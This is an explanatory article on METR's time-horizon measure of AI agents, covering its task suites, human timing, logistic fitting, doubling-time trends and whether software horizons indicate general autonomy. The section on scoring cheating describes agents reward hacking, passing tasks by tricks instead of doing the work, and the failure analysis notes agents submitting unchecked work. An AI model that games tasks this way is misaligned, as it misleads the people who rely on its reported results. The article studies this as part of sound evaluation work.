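# Does the doubling of AI task horizons measure general autonomy?

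## What is a time horizon and how is it measured?

A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of time. A system with a two-hour time horizon is estimated to have about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. On METR's tasks, nearly all of which are software work, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every few months. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors searching the chart of that growth for signs that the boom is slowing down or speeding up.

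General autonomy is the ability to pursue varied, loosely specified goals over long periods with little human help. For example, a manager might ask an employee to win back a lost customer, and the employee would work out over some months what that involves, whom to ask and when to change course. METR's tasks require much less autonomy. Each has a stated goal, a computer checks the result, and few would take a person longer than a working day. How much the doubling of time horizons on these tasks shows about general autonomy depends on what a time horizon measures, and therefore on how METR calculates it.

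A language model on its own only continues text. To let it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and runs a loop in which the model proposes an action, receives the result and proposes the next one. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can take many steps towards a goal. METR tests agents, so a horizon belongs to a model in a particular scaffold, even though people usually quote it with the model's name alone.

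METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Its staff split off from another AI safety non-profit in 2023. According to The Indian Express, its funding comes mainly from private philanthropies, and the major AI companies give it computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help testing their models.

### Why time is the unit

Researchers usually measure AI systems by counting how many tasks they complete in a fixed set, called a benchmark. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, described a problem with this approach in episode 47 of the AXRP podcast. The tasks in one benchmark tend to be about equally hard. Models fail most of them at first, then improve until their scores level off near the top and the benchmark can no longer measure progress. Comparing the models of 2019 with those of 2025 therefore meant using different benchmarks and judging by eye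 how much harder the newer ones were. METR wanted a single scale for the whole period and chose the time a task takes people, which researchers can estimate for both a multiple-choice question and a day of programming.

Two tasks can take the same time even when one seems harder. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave Rein the example of multiplying 67 by 34 by hand, which takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple kind of differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, yet it is in a sense the harder problem. Rein answered that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. Models already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, but they often fail at errands slightly harder than booking a flight, so a scale of ever rarer knowledge misses what they lack. Rein suggested that when expertise is held fixed, the time a task takes is closer to a measure of how many actions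 it requires, and perhaps of "something like agency more broadly". This is speculative, as he said, but it makes clear that a rising horizon is supposed to mean that agents complete longer pieces of work, whether or not the work takes rarer knowledge.

### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three suites. Of these, 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection of tasks that take humans between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplies seven hard problems in machine-learning research, each with a fixed length of eight hours. One is to recover as much as possible of a language model's original performance after its embeddings have been scrambled. Embeddings are the table that turns words into the numbers the model works on.

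The remaining 66 tasks are software atomic actions, or SWAA. They are single steps from a developer's day, between one and 30 seconds long, such as deciding which team should investigate an alert or filling in one missing word of code. METR wrote them so it could measure the oldest models. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) fail every task that takes a person more than a minute, and a model that fails every task has no measurable horizon. To avoid tilting the suite for or against the models, the task writers ran no model on the questions while drafting them. They wrote 71 and dropped those that more than one person failed.

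These examples from the paper give an idea of the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four files: run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md |
| 1 minute | Look up simple facts on Wikipedia and answer questions about them |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from example files |
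| 8 hours | Speed up a tool that replays trades on past data by writing custom code for graphics processors, aiming at a thirtyfold gain with no loss of function |

According to the paper, a task that takes around ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, and the shortest tasks that could stand alone as a project with some economic value take around an hour. Most SWAA tasks take two to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. Few tasks fall in between, so a horizon in that gap is hard to estimate precisely.

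METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running page of results and answers to common questions, describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Rein gave automatic checking as one reason for staying with software, since nobody knows how to write a program that can tell whether a short story is good. Another reason is that the dangers METR worries about most involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. These choices make the tasks tidier than most paid work, and in the 2025 paper agents did worse on the messier tasks.

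### Timing people

METR measures how long a task takes by paying people, called baseliners, to do it. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR records their screens and audio, partly to catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For the SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees in a custom web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of delay, too much to accurately time a question that takes two seconds to answer.

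The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one baseliner succeeds in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), while an ordinary average would be 75. METR used the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others on the same task, and it did not want the slowest to dominate the estimate. In RE-Bench, everyone gets eight hours to reach the best score they can, so the score varies rather than the time.

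Some tasks have no successful human attempt. In the paper's breakdown of its time estimates, 148 are based on human runs and 21, all for HCAST tasks, are the researchers' own estimates. The total is 169 because the breakdown lists six RE-Bench tasks instead of seven.

Whose time should count is partly a matter of choice. Rein gave the example of writing a short script to process a small data file, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior perhaps 15 or 30. METR looks for people who would plausibly do such work in their jobs, but they have no prior context for each task. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the project could be much quicker, which is one of several reasons critics dispute the human times.

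### Running the agents

The agents then attempt the same tasks. Most models in the 2025 paper ran in a plain scaffold. The model writes one command at a time in Python or Bash (the language of the command line), and the scaffold executes it and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so it got a more elaborate scaffold. At each step the model drafts a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six twice. The scaffold then executes the command with the best average score. Apart from a simple prompt for the SWAA questions, METR did not adapt the scaffolds to particular tasks. GPT-2 cannot take in enough text at once to run in the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, reasoning that the far more capable GPT-3 had also scored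 zero on them.

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR runs each task several times. In the 2025 paper, it ran each agent about eight times on each task. It now launches six runs per task, which comes to around 1,000 for each model. Before the full test, METR tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and remove accidental faults. Afterwards, human reviewers check suspected reward hacks, where an agent may have passed by a trick instead of doing the work, and change the scores where necessary.

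METR scores every run as a pass or a failure. Many tasks naturally have only these two outcomes. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the passing threshold at human level. In HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human baseliners had to reach, and in RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that completes most of an eight-hour research problem but misses the threshold therefore gets the same score as one that does nothing.

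### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR turns those passes and failures into one number. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, and the decline is fairly regular when time is counted in doublings instead of minutes. When success is averaged over all the models in the 2025 paper, a straight line on that scale accounts for about four fifths of the variation.

For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down towards zero on very long ones. With *t* for the human time in minutes, the formula is:

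log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The log-odds are 0 for an even chance, about 1.39 for an 80% chance and about −1.39 for 20%. Because log₂ counts doublings, *b* is how much the agent's log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length, and *a* is its log-odds on a one-minute task. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the *a* and *b* that best fit the agent's record. To keep large families of similar tasks from counting for too much, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine variants of one puzzle count as much as three unrelated tasks.

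Kwa and colleagues write the same curve in terms of the horizon. The log-odds equal β · (log *h* − log *t*), where *h* is the horizon, *t* is the task's human time, and β takes the place of *b*. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is exactly half. They borrowed the idea from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions together from the answers. METR takes the difficulty from the human times instead, so it only has to estimate the agent's parameters.

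For example, a hypothetical agent might have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The 80% horizon is one fifth as long, a difference of log₂(5), or about 2.32 halvings. Over those halvings, the log-odds of success rise from 0 to 1.39. So *b* is 1.39 / 2.32, or about 0.60, and *a* is *b* × log₂(120), or about 4.1.

The rest of the curve follows from these two numbers. A 15-minute task is three halvings below the horizon, so its log-odds are 3 × 0.60 = 1.8 and the predicted chance of success is about 86%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so its log-odds are −1.2 and the predicted chance is about 23%. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1.2 instead, an agent with the same 120-minute horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 54 minutes and would pass 97% of 15-minute tasks. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore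 have quite different success rates on shorter or longer tasks.

The invented agent resembles OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post relaying METR's results, lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes its *b* about 0.56. Across the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

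The curve has only two adjustable numbers, which makes it easy to explain but rather inflexible. Because it is symmetrical, it gives the invented agent a 20% horizon of ten hours (five times 120 minutes), even if the agent's actual record on ten-hour tasks is somewhat different. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations by one of the paper's main authors, acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at tasks around its 20% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. The author would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite had too few tasks to support much more than two numbers per agent.

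The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In the refit, difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily elsewhere. By this estimate, going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This matters most for the part of the chart where the best models' horizons were in that flat region. Above 30 minutes, METR's straight line looks like a fair description.

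Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. It was about seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR now calls the task set behind that result Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1). METR (2026) replaced it in January 2026 with TH1.1, which kept the method and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The current set still has too few long tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To place an agent's horizon at 20 hours with any confidence, METR would need many tasks of about that length that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

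### Reading the number

People at METR think the public reads too much into the chart. Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, saying so, and METR's FAQ addresses several misreadings.

The note of January 2026 describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour the agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The hours are human hours, and probably the most common misreading is to take them as how long the agent can work by itself. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. METR attributes this largely to their taking fewer steps, since they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Nor does an agent that runs all night on a job show an eight-hour horizon, since the job might have taken a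 person 20 minutes.

The word "serial" matters because METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent, self-contained and can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people or copies of a model could finish them all in an hour. Searching ten million words of text for a few particular items can be split up in the same way. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Under this definition, agents cannot lengthen their time horizon by stringing short tasks together.

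Some long tasks in the suite fit that picture less well than others. Rein described one that asks for a collision (two inputs with the same output) in an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm for condensing data into a short code. Attacks on the original MD5 have been published, and much of the work is knowing which one to adapt. Rein allowed that this task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. He also believed that its human time was estimated rather than measured from a successful baseline. Passing the task still counts towards a long horizon.

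According to METR, a 50% time horizon of two hours means something between being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each of them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, for example, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If each run were a fair coin toss, all six runs would agree on only about one task in 32. The thirds are rough, because "every time" means only a handful of runs, and an agent with an 85% chance of passing a task would pass it six times in a row more than a third of the time. Still, the pattern is too strong to be luck. The logistic curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives it a 58% chance on a 90-minute task and a 45% chance on a three-hour one. These figures are about right as an average over that range but wrong for most of the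 single tasks within it, because GPT-5 could either do those tasks or not, and a user can't tell which from the human time.

The average therefore depends on which tasks METR included. If there had been more tasks of the kind GPT-5 always fails, its measured horizon would have been shorter. METR says its figures apply to its own mix of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

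## How fast has the time horizon grown?

On METR's own mix of tasks, the horizon of the best models has grown nearly 2,000-fold. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds, as Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The pace of this growth is harder to state, because METR has published doubling times between 89 and 196 days. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

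### The original trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months (196 days) from 2019 to 2025. They already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

For that first set of results, METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth. Under linear growth, the horizon would gain the same number of minutes every year. Under exponential growth, it would double at a steady rate. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling would come sooner than the last, and the horizon would reach infinity at a definite date. The exponential curve fitted much better than the other two. METR also considers an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and later levels off, a poor fit, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That doesn't rule out a slowdown later. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, so small differences in the data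 would greatly change the estimate of where it levels off.

### The new task set of January 2026

TH1.1 changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the first paper, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It removed or revised tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily pass them by a trick. METR also replaced Vivaria, its in-house testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models that had a TH1 horizon. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and some had never been near the frontier.

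The doubling time now depends on the task set as well as on the starting year. The brackets give METR's confidence intervals where it published them:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both task sets show faster growth in recent years than over the whole period. But when METR changed the tasks and kept mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 also fell by a fifth, from 165 to 131 days. The measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions, at the start of that period, fell by 35% and 57%. Near the end, the measured horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These changes made the trend line steeper.

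METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new doubling time of 131 days still falls within the TH1 interval, which begins at 129. But this is weak evidence that the estimate is stable, because the interval describes how far it might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the 170 old ones, though it revised a third of those. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. If adding more tasks of the same general kind can shift it this much, tasks from quite different work could shift it further.

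The change of software from Vivaria to Inspect mattered less. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Two of the five, o3 and GPT-4o, had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria, which suggests they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the new tasks, METR tested three models with both systems, and each model's results were almost the same under either one.

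The 89-day doubling time deserves the most caution of these figures. It covers a short period, and METR gives no uncertainty interval for it. The best models' horizons also passed through the range from two to 30 minutes in 2024, and Fithian's refit suggests that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI systems. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and OpenAI's o1, from December, had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore have required only a small improvement in ability.

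Doubling times are less sensitive than the horizons themselves to uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both using several ways of handling those human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%.

### The March correction and the values for each model

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which keeps a fitted curve's parameters close to preset values so that the curve doesn't follow a small set of results too closely. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. All the doubling times above predate it, so the recent ones are probably too short. The effect should be small, because a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, and an 89-day doubling time implies seven or eight doublings between the start of 2024 and the release of Claude Opus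 4.5 in November 2025.

The same model can therefore have three different published horizons. In the table below, the TH1 and January columns come from METR's announcement of TH1.1. The last column uses the rounded values that Lee reported from METR's chart in April 2026, plus METR's later result for Claude Mythos Preview. Only values within the same column are comparable, since they share a task set and a calculation.

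| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1, January 2026 | TH1.1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h | 2.0 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.4 h | 1.7 h | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h | 3.6 h | 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h | 5.3 h | – |
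| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | – | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

Mixing columns can distort the growth rate. Taking GPT-5's horizon from TH1 and Claude Opus 4.6's from the corrected chart gives a fivefold rise in six months, but using the corrected column for both gives a fourfold rise.

### Why the measurement hit a ceiling

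To put an upper limit on an agent's horizon, METR needs long tasks that the agent fails, and it had few of them. The tasks it used to measure the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

The 31 tasks of at least eight hours in TH1.1 eased the problem for a while. Under TH1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 hours, 4.4 times the estimate. Under TH1.1, it was about 12 hours, or 2.3 times the estimate. But METR warned in the same announcement that even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate, because someone has to spend days on each to time it. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

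Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February 2026 and solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for it, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. A wide interval therefore means the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks. With a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon would take about 16 months to grow from five hours to 66.

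The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would have grown from six hours to a little over eight in those two months. Eight hours is well within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so the model may have been on the earlier trend or far above it. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

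A simplified calculation shows how little evidence separates a long horizon from a very long one. Suppose that all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours, and that an agent's log-odds of success fell by 0.60 with each doubling of task length, as for the invented agent above. The agent would then be expected to pass this many of them:

| Agent's 50% horizon | Chance of passing an eight-hour task | Expected passes out of 31 |
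|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 59% | 18 |
| 24 hours | 72% | 22 |
| 48 hours | 83% | 26 |

An agent thus needs three or four more passes to get a horizon of two days instead of one. Luck in which tasks METR included could easily change the number of passes by two or three. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't reduce this uncertainty much, since agents tend to pass a given task every time or not at all. The calculation also understates the uncertainty by treating the slope of 0.60 as known. METR has to estimate the slope too, and results on tasks that an agent nearly always passes provide little information about how quickly its success rate would fall on longer ones.

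When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it therefore gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. This shows that growth had continued, but not how fast, because the true value might be 20 hours or 100. The newsletter essay *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the model as having completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, which is a much weaker achievement than a 16-hour horizon. On the curve used in the table above, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would pass about 44% of 16-hour tasks.

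### How the scoring of cheating changes the result

Because there are so few long tasks, each decision about how to score a suspicious pass also affects the estimated time horizon more. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspected reward hacks, and its reviewers then score them.

There is no neutral way to score runs in which the agent reward hacks. Counting the hack as a pass credits the agent with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes the agent couldn't do the task honestly, which the run does not establish. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions but shrinks an already small set of long tasks. METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on this choice.

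The simplified set of 31 eight-hour tasks gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose an agent passes 22 of them, and reviewers find that it cheated on four of the 22:

| Treatment of the four reward hacks | Score | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 22 of 31 | about 22 hours |
| Leave them out | 18 of 27 | about 18 hours |
| Count them as failures | 18 of 31 | about 12 hours |

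Four runs nearly double the horizon if they are counted as successes, and whether they should be depends on what the measurement is for. A researcher who fears that an agent could do dangerous work if it tried would worry that the strict score, which counts them as failures, understates its ability. For an employer who wants to leave a job to the agent and accept the result, a faked success is a failure, and arguably a worse one than admitting that the task was too hard.

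### The update of November 2026

METR published a third task set, TH2, on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it as part of their evidence on whether public models could accelerate AI research and development, and warn that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work.

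The time horizon has continued to grow exponentially, doubling roughly every 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports both figures, citing the news site The Information. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth in a year. METR reported a shorter doubling time of 89 days in January for models since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks and periods, and METR corrected its calculation in between, so the difference doesn't mean growth has slowed. The first published figure was seven months, although Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original chart in their November coverage as showing a doubling every four months.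 Four months is closer to the TH1.1 trend since 2023, so the doubling time has not simply fallen from four months to 3.6.

The result for GPT-6 Astra agrees only loosely with the earlier measurements. OpenAI released the model in September 2026, seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon began at 12 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours by then, close to a 40-hour working week. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, so the same calculation could give anything from 19 to more than 250 hours.

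TH2 still shows that the horizon kept growing at a similar pace, which Claude Mythos Preview's lower bound could not. If agents that did well on eight-hour tasks had struggled with much longer ones, the horizon would have stalled once METR could measure it again. How strongly this supports a week-long horizon depends on the accuracy of the human time estimates, because estimating a three-day task at five days lengthens the horizon of every agent that passes it.

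## Why might software tasks say something about general autonomy?

People who take METR's chart as evidence of more than programming ability usually argue that long tasks of any kind require planning, tool use and recovery from mistakes, and that an agent that can write code can do much other work on a computer. They add that AI models tend to improve at many things at once, so improvement in one field suggests improvement in others.

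### What agents got better at

A question that takes three seconds, such as which of four files is a shell script, needs only knowledge. On an eight-hour software task, the agent has to choose an approach, notice when it isn't working and remember what it has already tried. An agent organising a conference or auditing a company's accounts would have to do the same. If horizons grew because agents improved at these things, at least part of the improvement should carry over to other long jobs.

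Kwa and colleagues looked for the causes by comparing runs from older and newer models. They chose five groups of tasks on which the newer models did much better, including machine-learning training and cybersecurity contests, and paid contractors to read every run. The newer models were better at using tools, reasoning and writing code, and much more likely to try something else after a mistake. The researchers also sorted a sample of failed runs by cause:

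| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up early or submitting unchecked work | 8 | 16 |
| Mistaken reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall in repeated actions is the paper's best evidence that agents gained something any autonomous agent needs. Some of the fall may come from the scaffold, though, because o1's was more elaborate than GPT-4's. Planning failures did not become a smaller share of all failures, but planning may still have improved, since o1 passed more tasks and its failures came from harder ones. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting unchecked work, and an agent that does this would be hard to leave alone for a week. The sample is small, and o1 dates from 2024, so the comparison can't explain the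 growth in task horizons since then.

### Doing other work through code

Every HCAST task can be solved by editing text from a command line. From a command line, a program can also search the web, query a sales database, send email and operate any software that accepts instructions from other programs. An agent that works well this way therefore has the means to do much of what an analyst or a bookkeeper does, but it also needs to know what to do with them. For example, an employee who has to win back a lost customer could send the messages with a short script, but would still have to decide what to offer and when to stop writing.

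Some people make a bolder claim, known as "coding is all you need", that if agents can program well enough to automate much of AI research, that research will produce systems that are better at everything else. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, considers this hypothesis a crux for whether METR's results generalise, and wants someone to test it. But the hypothesis is about what software ability would cause later, so even if it is true, today's agents could have long horizons on software tasks and very little general autonomy.

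### Scores that rise together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor influenced all the scores. AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. The median for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, is 0.68, only slightly below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in other fields.

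Epoch AI merges such scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

log-odds of the score = α · (*C* − *D*)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Expected scores follow the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, but the difficulty comes from the AI scores instead of from how long tasks take humans. The researchers fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models took several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

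Ho and colleagues then checked how closely capability tracks METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested it on the rest, where capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The line works out as:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · *C* − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so its horizon should be about three hours. METR estimated 2.3 hours using its first task set. GPT-4, at 1.60, should have a horizon of just under four minutes, and METR estimated 5.4 minutes. The published index uses a different scale. When it launched, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

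Single benchmarks mostly predicted horizons less well, with a median of 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were worse than guessing the average. A mixture of mathematics, science and other tests therefore predicted METR's software results better than another software test did. This is probably the best statistical evidence that the horizon reflects something broader than programming, although the researchers tested the line on only about ten models, and on fewer for the single benchmarks.

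All these figures are weaker evidence than they look because newer models are better at almost everything. In a primary school, shoe size and reading ability correlate strongly because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but the correlation nearly disappears within a single class. Epoch AI warns of the same problem with METR's horizons. Its data cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

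Comparing models of about the same age is more informative. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this with four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared, it accounted for 64%. Models may be starting to specialise, but Krakauer acknowledges that four are too few to establish this. With only four models, the leading factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if scores on the different benchmarks were unrelated.

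Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, raises a related problem with the speed-up of 2024, which appears in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons. People design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do, and developers then train for them. The two measures may therefore share a distortion rather than confirm each other.

### Time as a scale for general intelligence

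Even if abilities do rise together, task length may not be a good scale for all of them. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed such a scale two years before METR's chart. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Ngo wanted to replace this single threshold with a range. He defined a *t*-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* to work on the task.

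A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks like looking up facts and answering questions about a short text. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing patients. A one-day AGI would have to beat them at negotiating business deals and running scientific experiments, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup and supervising large projects. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

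He chose time because he thinks staying coherent for a long time is very difficult, even for people. The longer a language model works on a task, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more time, so developers can gather less data.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human task times from AI results, describes METR's horizon as putting Ngo's idea into practice. But METR uses a set of mostly software tasks instead of "most cognitive tasks", and requires a 50% success rate instead of better performance than most experts. An agent with a 16-hour horizon is therefore not a 16-hour AGI, and might not even be a one-hour AGI, since Ngo's examples for one hour include doing therapy and learning the rules of new games.

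A reader who had helped design an unusual kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser) objected to measuring AI by how long tasks take people. The reader had spent a month or two developing ideas about the device that existed nowhere on the internet, and thought such work was "forever beyond" language models. Yet the reader expected models to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, which might also take a person a month. Ngo agreed that one-month tasks would not all become possible at once, but he expected them to become possible closer together than people would otherwise think. Inferring general autonomy from software horizons relies on much the same assumption.

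### Which sceptical claims the trend bears on

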